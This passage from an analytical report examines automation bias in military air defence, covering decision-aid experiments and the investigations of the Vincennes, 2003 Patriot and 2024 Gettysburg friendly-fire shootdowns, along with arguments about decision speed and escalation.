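The experiment also can't separate the effect of the display from that of the training. Five teams used the display without the training in 1998, but only to rehearse the procedure, and the final comparison excludes them. The aided teams did better at exchanging information, communicating and taking the initiative, all of which the training taught directly.

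### Machines that recommend and machines that act

Later experiments tested software that is more automated than the TADMUS display. Researchers rank such software by its degree of automation, which rises from analysing information to recommending a decision to acting.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* summarises a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that operators generally perform better and work less hard as the degree of automation rises. It also found that they know less about the situation and perform worse if they have to take over. Researchers call this tradeoff the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

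Tatasciore, Loft and colleagues at the University of Western Australia looked for this effect in a simulated submarine control room in *The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (2020). Undergraduates followed the ships around the submarine on a display, classified them by their behaviour and marked when each came closest. Some had software that gathered and analysed information, others had software that recommended decisions, and the rest worked by hand. Late in the session, the software either stopped or gave wrong advice.

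Software that recommended decisions improved students' performance most and reduced their workload. Software that only analysed information helped moderately and made them less aware of the situation. Students using either kind did worse at the part of the job that the software didn't cover. The lumberjack effect, in which people with more automation do worse when it fails, mostly did not appear. Students with recommendations took over about as well as the others, even when the advice turned out to be wrong.

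In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?*, the group then compared software that recommends a classification with software that classifies ships itself. When the software classified the ships, participants' workload fell, and they did no worse at their remaining tasks than people without automation. But they were less likely than participants who received recommendations and entered each answer themselves to notice when the software began misclassifying ships.

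This bears directly on the difference between consent and veto aboard ship. An officer who has to approve each engagement handles every track at least briefly, while one with only a veto has to notice errors unprompted, which people do less reliably in the kind of experiment just described. The comparison with missile defence is still loose, because the students tracked slow ships, were not under fire, and killed no one when they misclassified a ship.

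*Teammates Instead of Tools* reports an experiment in which software agents acted either with participants' consent or subject to their veto. Participants correctly identified significantly more targets in either mode than when they worked manually. So people can gain from both modes when the software works well.

### Two kinds of automation bias

Automation bias has two forms. An error of commission means following wrong advice, as when software labels an airliner hostile and the officer approves the shot despite signs that the label is wrong. An error of omission means missing something because the software raised no alert. If a classifier labels an attack boat as a fishing boat, for example, the officer may never look at it.

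A wrong recommendation at least draws the officer's attention to the track in question. To catch a threat the software has missed, someone has to keep checking tracks that it has classified as harmless, and on a busy day there may be dozens. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) raises the concern that such over-reliance erodes people's ability to keep meaningful control of the system.

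Better software can make automation bias worse. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, people make significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. People check an aid less when it is nearly always right because checking rarely finds a mistake.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. A crew can show both tendencies, for instance by ignoring alerts from a system with a history of false alarms but assuming there is no threat when it gives no alert.

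### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

In the largest experiment on the subject, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults from the general public, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's.

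After five practice rounds, each participant did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft obscured. In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The results are weak evidence about real experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

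Three years later, in May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
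| Switching rate, adviser described as thoroughly tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switching rate, adviser described as still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, while the public hardly did. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference to the cadets.

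Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training, including training with AI, may explain the result, but they acknowledge they can't prove it. Their regression gives some reason for doubt. It adjusted for background in AI, trust in AI, practice score, age and sex, and only being in the West Point group predicted fewer errors. If knowledge of AI protected the cadets, people in both groups who knew more about it should also have made fewer errors. The cadets may have been more motivated, or more used to defending a decision. They also took the test after ChatGPT had become widely known, while most of the public sample took it before.

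Members of the public also did barely better than guessing in the practice rounds, which had no time limit. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own first answer to an adviser's, so some of the public's switching may have been sensible.

The study's most surprising result is that both groups apparently rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the rounds analysed. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias, but the 45% may instead reflect how rounds were counted. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it cannot have excluded the rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. If so,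 the 45% greatly overstates aversion. The 8.3% and 18.2% would also be too low as measures of how often people gave in to wrong advice that contradicted them, because some participants already had the same wrong answer as the AI and so had no reason to change it.

The AI in this experiment was wrong about half the time. A fielded system should be right far more often, so its users would have good reason to trust it. If Lyell and Coiera are correct, that reliability would also make them worse at catching its mistakes. The 8.3% is therefore a poor forecast for a real crew. The experiment also couldn't test errors of omission, because every participant who could change an answer had first received advice.

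Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", but that it shows what training could achieve. The cadets are even less representative of a destroyer's crew. They volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit and looked at one picture at a time, alone, with no other tasks and no danger.

### Reasons take time to read

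Showing the machine's reasons ought to help people catch its mistakes. One TADMUS panel showed them simply, as evidence for and against. Officers said this panel helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. They rated the mainly text-based panels harder to use than those they could take in at a glance, and looked most often at the track's history and current data.

An explanation can also make people trust a wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations that are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The review found that features that make people verify the answer worked best. Suppose software labels an aircraft hostile because it is inbound and sent no IFF reply. If the software already used those two facts to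 reach its answer, repeating them gives the officer no further evidence that the label is right, even though they sound convincing. The officer learns more from being told about evidence against the label, such as the aircraft climbing along an airline route.

Reading and checking such a list might take five or ten seconds. An officer with several minutes to decide can easily spare that time, but one with 20 seconds would probably read the label and ignore the reasons.

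Short deadlines tend to increase reliance on automation, and Horowitz and Kahn considered this so well established that they didn't test it separately. But people without aids also decide worse under time pressure. In the baseline tests for TADMUS, time pressure and ambiguous information made officers more likely to fixate on one task or look only for evidence that supported their first view. A fair test therefore has to compare officers with and without an aid under time pressure.

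### A biased crew can still make fewer mistakes

Software that is much better than its user can reduce errors even if the user never checks its output. Suppose an officer identifies 1,000 tracks and would get 80% right alone. The table shows the number of wrong identifications with an aid that is right 95% of the time, and with the same aid after an enemy has learned to fool it and cut its accuracy to 60%. The figures are invented.

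| | Aid is right 95% of the time | Aid is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Officer ignores the aid | 200 errors | 200 errors |
| Officer always follows the aid | 50 errors | 400 errors |
| Officer catches half of its mistakes but overrules 5% of its correct answers | about 73 errors | 230 errors |

When the aid is accurate, the officer does best by always following it. Checking its recommendations makes results slightly worse because the officer overrules more correct answers than wrong ones. After the aid deteriorates, always following it doubles the officer's errors, while checking prevents most of that increase. The value of checking therefore depends on whether the aid's accuracy might change without warning, which is much more likely against an enemy who can adapt than in a simulator.

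The table counts all errors equally, though a crew that mistakes a missile for an airliner can lose its ship, and a crew that makes the opposite mistake can kill everyone on the airliner. An aid could halve total errors and still increase the number of airliners shot down. None of the experiments above included enough rare, disastrous cases to measure that effect.

### Where the saved time goes

In *Decisions, Decisions ... and Even More Decisions*, a field trial of planning software for land warfare, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues (2010) complained that people often claim, without proper scientific testing, that such systems make decisions quicker and better. Supporters of decision aids often argue that a faster recommendation gives an officer more time to think.

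The first TADMUS experiment offers some indirect evidence. With the new display, teams spent less of their time reading sensor data to each other over their headsets. Discussion of a track's intent or how to respond to it took up no larger a share of their talk than before, though the researchers had thought it might. The officers may have used the quiet to think, which the recordings couldn't capture. They tended to refer to tracks more precisely, and their teammates were slightly more likely to query an ambiguous order, although that difference could be chance.

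In the last TADMUS experiment, the aided teams seem to have deliberated more. They had also spent hours learning to question their own assessments, so the training may have contributed more to this than the display did.

On land, the US Army has used the time saved by software to do more with fewer people. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data to find targets. With it, 20 people in an Army corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war with Iran, the system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. There is no public figure for how long anyone spent checking each target. Staff in the first DASH experiment likewise handled twice as many problems once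 software sped up their decisions.

A commander choosing targets can attack fewer of them and check each one longer, but when a ship is under attack, the enemy decides how many threats arrive and when. The time left for checking then depends on the interval between new tracks. The next table uses the earlier example, in which an approval takes 14 seconds without the aid and 4 seconds with it.

| A new track arrives every | Spare time per track without the aid | Spare time per track with the aid |
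|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 16 seconds | 26 seconds |
| 10 seconds | None; the queue grows | 6 seconds |
| 5 seconds | None; the queue grows | 1 second |
| 3 seconds | None; the queue grows | None; the queue grows |

When tracks arrive slowly, the officer can spend all ten saved seconds on checking. At one track every ten seconds, the officer needs four of those seconds to keep the queue from growing and has six left for checking. At one every five seconds, as in the kind of attack the software is meant for, keeping up takes nearly all the saved time and leaves almost none for extra checks.

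An officer learns something about a track by working out its course and speed by hand, so one who receives a finished recommendation may need part of the saved time to catch up. In the earlier weapon-choice example, the aid cut the officer's time from 16 seconds to 7. If the check took 9 seconds instead of 6 because the officer was seeing the track for the first time, the saving would shrink from 9 seconds to 6.

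Orders and staffing also affect how people use the time saved. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation could instruct personnel, through its procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who then approves a wrong recommendation is following those procedures, and training the officer to resist automation bias would not fix the problem. A navy could also use the time saved to justify a smaller watch team, leaving each remaining person as busy as before.

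Researchers could test the claim directly in a simulator. They would give trained crews the same recommendation early in some runs and late in others, keep the deadline for firing fixed, and count how many further checks the crews made before firing. They could also vary the number of tracks to find the point at which crews stop making the extra checks. No such experiment with a naval crew appears to have been published.

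## What went wrong when crews fired on the wrong aircraft?

Mistaken shootdowns are too rare for simulator studies to measure, but investigations show how some of them happened. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets during the invasion of Iraq, and in 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a fighter from the carrier it was protecting. The investigators did not consider what a modern decision aid would have done, so this section's claims about that are inference.

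### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Fighters used the same airfield, and the flight was 27 minutes late. About seven minutes after takeoff, *Vincennes* shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

Aegis had recorded the radar tracks and every button the operators pressed, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team could compare its records with the crew's recollections. The times below come from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

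| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) and altitude recorded by Aegis | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, 900 feet | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship reports an F-14 and says it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
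| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain decides not to fire yet |
| 06:53:45 | About 15 miles, over 11,000 feet | Reports of falling altitude begin around this time |
| 06:54:05 | Just under 12 miles, about 12,400 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

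The first label came from a standing order to treat every track that originated in Iran as an assumed enemy. The F-14 label came from a misleading IFF reading. Civil and military aircraft both answer in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The airliner sent only a Mode III code throughout its flight, but the identification supervisor's panel briefly showed a Mode II code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

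That panel accepted replies only from a set distance, and the setting did not follow the selected track automatically. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and did not move the setting for almost 90 seconds. Investigators concluded that he had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, whose signal reached the ship because of atmospheric layering that day. The main Aegis computer never attached the Mode II code to the airliner, but an operator still tagged the track as an F-14 on the large display.

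The crew had two chances to correct the label. A sailor checked the airline schedule and found no matching flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the late departure. An officer also jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Captain Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgment, but the label did not change.

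### How a climb became a descent

The altitude reports that reached the captain were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, began reporting over the internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports.

The coordinator's console showed altitude only as a changing number, so he had to remember the previous reading to see that the aircraft was climbing steadily. The large displays in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time.

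The investigators could not fully explain the error. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they expect. The coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, so he expected it to dive.

He may also have confused altitude with distance, or called out distances that others heard as altitudes. As the airliner flew from 15 miles away to 10, it climbed from about 11,000 feet to 13,000. Its distance in miles and its altitude in thousands of feet were therefore both between 10 and 15, and a listener could easily have mistaken "twelve, eleven, ten" for altitudes.

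Another possible source of confusion is the track number. *Vincennes* first gave the airliner track number 4474, then adopted 4131, which the frigate USS *Sides* had given it. The British destroyer HMS *Manchester* soon used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and an operator on *Vincennes* selected that track for five seconds. The friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The identification supervisor later remembered the airliner flying at 445 knots, but its real speed was about 380. The investigators ruled out a mix-up of tracks in the data link. Someone could still have read out the wrong track's data, but the similar speeds may be a coincidence.

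Several people remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. Investigators traced one of these memories to a reading taken 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

The false report then spread because people repeated it without checking, which can make one mistake sound like several independent reports. One radar operator told investigators he had heard that the aircraft had dropped by 5,000 to 6,000 feet, but his console didn't show altitude. The captain's main adviser on air defence had the correct altitude on his console but passed on the spoken reports instead. He said afterwards that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The captain was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and relied on the adviser.

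Other operators in the same room had been reading out the correct altitudes in their radio warnings to the aircraft, giving 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 feet.

The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false report that the aircraft was descending mattered. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it was probably not decisive, because even a climbing aircraft could have attacked and the captain had other reasons for suspicion. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Both supported the captain's decision, given what his crew had told him. The American military was investigating itself, so the investigation's recordings are stronger evidence than its verdict on blame. But Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis system's data.

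The captain of *Sides*, 18 miles to the east, judged the aircraft harmless after considering its course past his ship, its lack of radar emissions and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading towards him and he was not manoeuvring hard in a gunfight.

### Would a faster aid have saved the airliner?

A faster recommendation to fire would probably not have helped, and it could have made the mistake happen sooner. The captain had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from an F-14. The recorded distances and speeds suggest he waited about 80 seconds. An aid that treated the silent, approaching aircraft as an assumed enemy might have kept advising him to fire during that time.

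The simple threat score in the earlier example doesn't account for climb, and would have given the airliner 80 points once it was within about 9.5 miles. Easier weapon controls would not have helped either. One officer kept pressing the wrong buttons, and a missile operator requested an illuminator more than 20 times before the system accepted the request, but almost all of this happened before the captain turned the key.

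The crew most needed a reliable display of information the ship already had. The Chairman recommended examining a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large display, which requires only comparing successive altitudes and no machine learning. An aid could also have listed the aircraft's climb and the absence of a Mode II code in the main computer as evidence against the F-14 label, as the later TADMUS display listed evidence against an assessment.

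A learned classifier might have recognised the airliner from its flight path. The Persian Gulf had more than 1,000 commercial flights a week, so developers would have had plenty of training examples. But the airliner's speed was within the 350 to 400 knots that Iranian F-14s flew on patrol, and an attacker could also follow an airway. The classifier's warning would have been useful only if the captain noticed it among the reports he was hearing. He had about 3 minutes 40 seconds after first learning of the possible threat, so a warning that took ten seconds to calculate could still have arrived in time.

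### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a land-based US Army missile-defence system, but its crews face much the same problem as a ship's watch team. They have a radar track, an IFF query, a label from the software and little time to decide whether to fire. The two Patriot cases are especially relevant to naval automation because the software itself mislabelled the jets.

Late on 22 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It was at almost 18,000 feet and had just begun to descend when a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, received no answer and fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

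The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several failures combined. The Patriot software used fixed criteria, not machine learning. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The RAF inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

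The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, though a total power failure would presumably have disabled both modes.

The battery was also without its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters and other units by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

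In the second case, in April, Patriot software classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a battery shot it down, killing the pilot. Another American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile system. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the pilot's aircraft first.

### A small error rate among 41,000 flights

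*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army study of how people and the system worked together, reports that American Patriot units had 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and two (18%) were mistaken engagements of friendly jets.

Patriot's error rate was much lower per flight than per engagement. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 of them. Nearly a fifth of its engagements were still wrong, because friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, pointed out that 60 batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. A classifier therefore needs an extremely low error rate before a crew can safely fire on its label alone.

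The board found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This design suited heavy missile attacks but not skies full of friendly aircraft. But Patriot did engage all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. Any change that slowed the crew down had to preserve that protection.

Hawley traces the operators' trust in Patriot back many years. Operational tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers hadn't fully fixed the problem, and operator training didn't include the warnings. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 encouraged users to trust it. Crews practised fixed drills more than judgement, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's own inquiry called the system "too lethal"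 for crews trained to "such a limited standard".

According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. As a result, some of the skills they needed to track all the aircraft around them had deteriorated.

Hawley's team relied on inquiry documents, interviews and observations of training rather than a controlled experiment. The team can therefore explain how automation bias might have developed in the crews, but cannot estimate how many better-trained crews would have made the same mistake. Hawley places much of the responsibility on earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders, because the operators did what the Army had taught them to do.

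A faster recommendation would probably not have saved the Tornado. The battery's crew had about a minute to act, and the RAF inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting was risky, because the track could have been a real missile flying at the battery's radar.

A better aid might have used the minute to show how broad the criteria were, warn that the Mode 1 codes were missing or query other units about the track, though the query would have required a working connection. Too little is public about the F/A-18 shootdown to say what would have worked. The Defense Science Board found that the data were often insufficient to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

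The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training. Human approval alone would not have prevented the Tornado shootdown, because the missile crew itself decided to fire.

### USS Gettysburg and its own carrier's jets

On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* was directing air defence for the *Harry S. Truman* carrier group in the Red Sea. The group attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. As the carrier's jets returned to land, the cruiser's watch team mistook two F/A-18s for cruise missiles. The team fired one SM-2 at each between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT, according to the investigation timeline reported by Air Force Times.

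The two people in the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. They survived. The crew of the second jet used its afterburners and nearly ejected too, but the missile passed about 100 feet away. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The Navy released its investigation a year later, with many passages blacked out. According to quotations in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF system sometimes showed out-of-date replies, failed to show replies in the newer encrypted Mode 5, or did not match replies to tracks. The sailors on watch did not know it wasn't working at the time.

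Link 16, which the ships and aircraft use to share tracks, had also become unreliable and had been down for about three hours earlier that night. The ship's main radar had reduced coverage until shortly before the shots because a helicopter was landing, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft had problems too.

The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown". The watch was changing, and observers on *Gettysburg* believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The crew also believed IFF was working, so a cruise missile seemed a plausible explanation for an unknown track near the carrier.

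Knowing about the IFF fault should have changed how the crew interpreted a missing reply. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, a missing reply raises an inbound track's chance of being hostile from 31% to 57%. If the ship's own equipment has failed completely, all aircraft appear silent, so a missing reply is no evidence that an aircraft is hostile and the chance stays at 31%.

The crew also had little practice working with the group. *Gettysburg* had operated with it on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise to two days. Nobody on the cruiser had helped plan the strike, so members of the watch team did not understand when the jets would return or by what route. The captain was surprised when commanders reassigned strike aircraft to defend the group, and he raised his concern with them.

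### Almost five minutes without a cease-fire order

At 11:25 the carrier group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on a track that others had identified as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The group's battle watch captain, the staff officer overseeing the fight, took almost five minutes to order *Gettysburg* to hold or cease fire. The War Zone also reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

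The delay was much longer than the interval between the launches. A cease-fire that reached the ship within seconds of the first warning might have prevented the second shot, but one five minutes later could only prevent further shots, such as one at the third jet. Relaying the warning faster from the aircraft to the people firing could have helped.

A faster weapon recommendation would probably not have helped. An aid using the same IFF data, Link 16 data and "unknown" label could have reached the same wrong conclusion sooner. It might have done better if it had monitored its own inputs and warned the watch team that IFF had stopped identifying friendly aircraft. Another useful aid could have compared how many jets had taken off with how many had landed. Both would have depended on somebody entering or sharing accurate information.

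None of the public accounts attributes the shootdown to an AI recommendation. They describe faulty equipment, poor coordination and decisions by the crew, though some findings are redacted. They also do not specify whether an Aegis rule or a person labeled the jets "unknown".

The investigators still concluded that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, acknowledged that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and limited proficiency.

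Official and press summaries differ on how much the equipment mattered. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists only the lack of joint training, too little challenge from others on the cruiser, and poor cohesion in the group. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failure contributed, but also lists the IFF and radar malfunctions as causes of the "unknown" labels. The War Zone quotes passages that list the IFF and Link 16 problems among the circumstances that made the decision to fire imprudent. Those passages support treating equipment as part of the cause, though the captain could have done more to allow for the faults.

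The Navy's later repairs also suggest that the problem went beyond one crew. A Navy officer told reporters in December 2025 that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. By then the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and had introduced 15 training initiatives. The officer said the software work was still under way. These figures don't measure how much less likely another shootdown has become.

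The German frigate *Hessen* made a similar mistake in the Red Sea in February 2024, when it fired two missiles at an American Reaper drone. Both missed. The German defence ministry said that the ship had first asked its allies about the drone and that none had claimed it. As with *Gettysburg*, the crew lacked information that somebody on its own side had.

### What a faster aid would have changed

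The main error arose in a different place in each of the three cases with detailed investigations. The Patriot column covers the Tornado shootdown because there is much less public evidence on the F/A-18.

| | *Vincennes* | Patriot and the Tornado | *Gettysburg* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system showed | A climbing aircraft with a Mode III code; a separate IFF panel briefly showed a military code | An anti-radiation missile | Unknown tracks |
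| What the crew believed | A descending F-14 was attacking | A missile was attacking the battery | Cruise missiles were attacking the ships |
| Main source of error | People misread or misreported correct data | Software misclassified the aircraft | Shared identification data failed, and the crew did not know |
| Likely effect of a faster recommendation to fire | An earlier shot | An earlier shot, with less chance of reclassification | The same mistake, possibly sooner |
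| Aid that might have helped | A clear display of altitude trend and conflicting evidence | Narrower criteria and a link to other units | A warning about failed IFF and a faster cease-fire |

The last two rows are inferences. People and equipment also contributed in every case. For example, the *Vincennes* IFF panel was easy to misuse, and *Gettysburg*'s crew could have questioned whether all the jets had landed.

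Better information was often available nearby. An officer on *Vincennes* suggested that the aircraft was an airliner, and the carrier group's staff saw friendly markings on one of *Gettysburg*'s targets. The Patriot crew would probably have benefited from the wider picture that other units had. Getting such information to the person about to fire could prevent more mistakes than choosing a weapon a few seconds sooner. In 2005 the Defense Science Board warned that Patriot, Aegis and early-warning aircraft were far from sharing a common picture. Almost 20 years later, the *Gettysburg* crew had the same kind of problem within a single carrier group.

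These cases all involve crews that fired when they should not have, so they can make waiting look safer than it is. USS *Stark*, which waited, was hit in the same gulf 14 months before *Vincennes* fired. After that attack, American commanders received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first, and Fogarty listed the attack among the reasons the *Vincennes* captain decided to engage. A decision aid that recommends holding fire more often might have saved the airliner, but the navy using it would also have to measure how many more real missiles would get through.

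## What happens to the tempo of fighting when both sides speed up?

The calculations so far have assumed an enemy who doesn't adapt when a ship gets faster software. A real enemy can buy similar software and change how it attacks. A ship's advantage in tempo depends on how fast its opponent acts, so the advantage can disappear when the opponent catches up.

### Boyd's loop and hyperwar

The argument that the faster side wins comes largely from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and military theorist. He described combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. Suppose two warships are hunting each other, and one takes ten minutes per loop while the other takes five. By the time the slower ship acts on what it saw, the faster one has acted twice. The slower ship's order then suits a situation that no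 longer exists, and the ship has to start again from a worse position.

Speed helps only if the crew understands the situation correctly. The crew of *Vincennes* acted in time, but it had mistaken an airliner for a fighter.

In 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, took the argument much further in their article "On Hyperwar". The American Security Project, a think tank, quotes their definition of hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the loop, so responses become almost instantaneous. According to C4ISRNet's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017), the article depicts swarms of autonomous weapons that fight without waiting for human decisions. According to *AI Will Change War*, in 2021 they still expected automation to minimise human control over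 most decisions, but they also called for safer and more explainable systems.

Hyperwar is a prediction, and Husain's company stood to gain if armed forces believed it. *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (Watson, 2026) makes the more modest claim that AI changes when force becomes possible and decisive, as well as how much destruction it causes. Quick decisions may not be enough to win. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) argues that strategic air power failed in the 2026 war with Iran even with AI's help.

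### A missile in flight and a decision to attack

Boyd's comparison fits poorly once a missile is in the air. The ship is then racing the missile, and in the earlier example it has 31 seconds whether the enemy took five minutes or five hours to order the attack, so a faster defence helps however quickly the enemy makes decisions. The risk of escalation is also fairly low. An interceptor that destroys a missile kills nobody, and one fired at a false track usually just wastes ammunition. The main danger is that the track is an aircraft with people on board.

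A commander deciding whether to attack a ship or a base usually has no such deadline. The pressure to act quickly comes from fear that the enemy will fire first, and a mistake can kill people and invite retaliation. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) reports a scenario from Stephen Herzog, a professor who works on nuclear nonproliferation. American forces try to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile, but the launch fails. An AI battle-management system then assigns the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. This is efficient, but China may have seconds instead of minutes to work out whether it is under nuclear attack. Herzog objects that this removes time for interpretation, signalling and restraint.

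Speed can also be part of a threat. In a 2019 paper that Keating describes, Michael Horowitz imagined the US Navy enforcing the 1962 blockade of Cuba with a system programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that tried to pass. If Soviet leaders believed the system would fire without waiting for President Kennedy's orders, they might have turned back. But Kennedy would have had to trust the software to interpret an ambiguous incident correctly. The Belfer Center at Harvard expects American leaders to limit autonomous weapons in a blockade of Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation and because advanced AI is hard to understand from outside.

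For a ship, defence and attack can overlap. Shooting down a bomber before it releases its missile spares the ship those 31 seconds, but it kills a crew that has not yet fired.

### How attackers and defenders speed each other up

A common argument for automating a ship's defences is that missiles are getting faster. In *Navies must focus on auto EW systems to survive hypersonic missiles* (Chuter, 2017), Paul Bradbeer, a sales manager at the British electronic-warfare company MASS, argued that hypersonic missiles would give too little warning for people to approve each response. He wanted machine learning to interpret the signs of an attack, and thought machines might also start the countermeasures.

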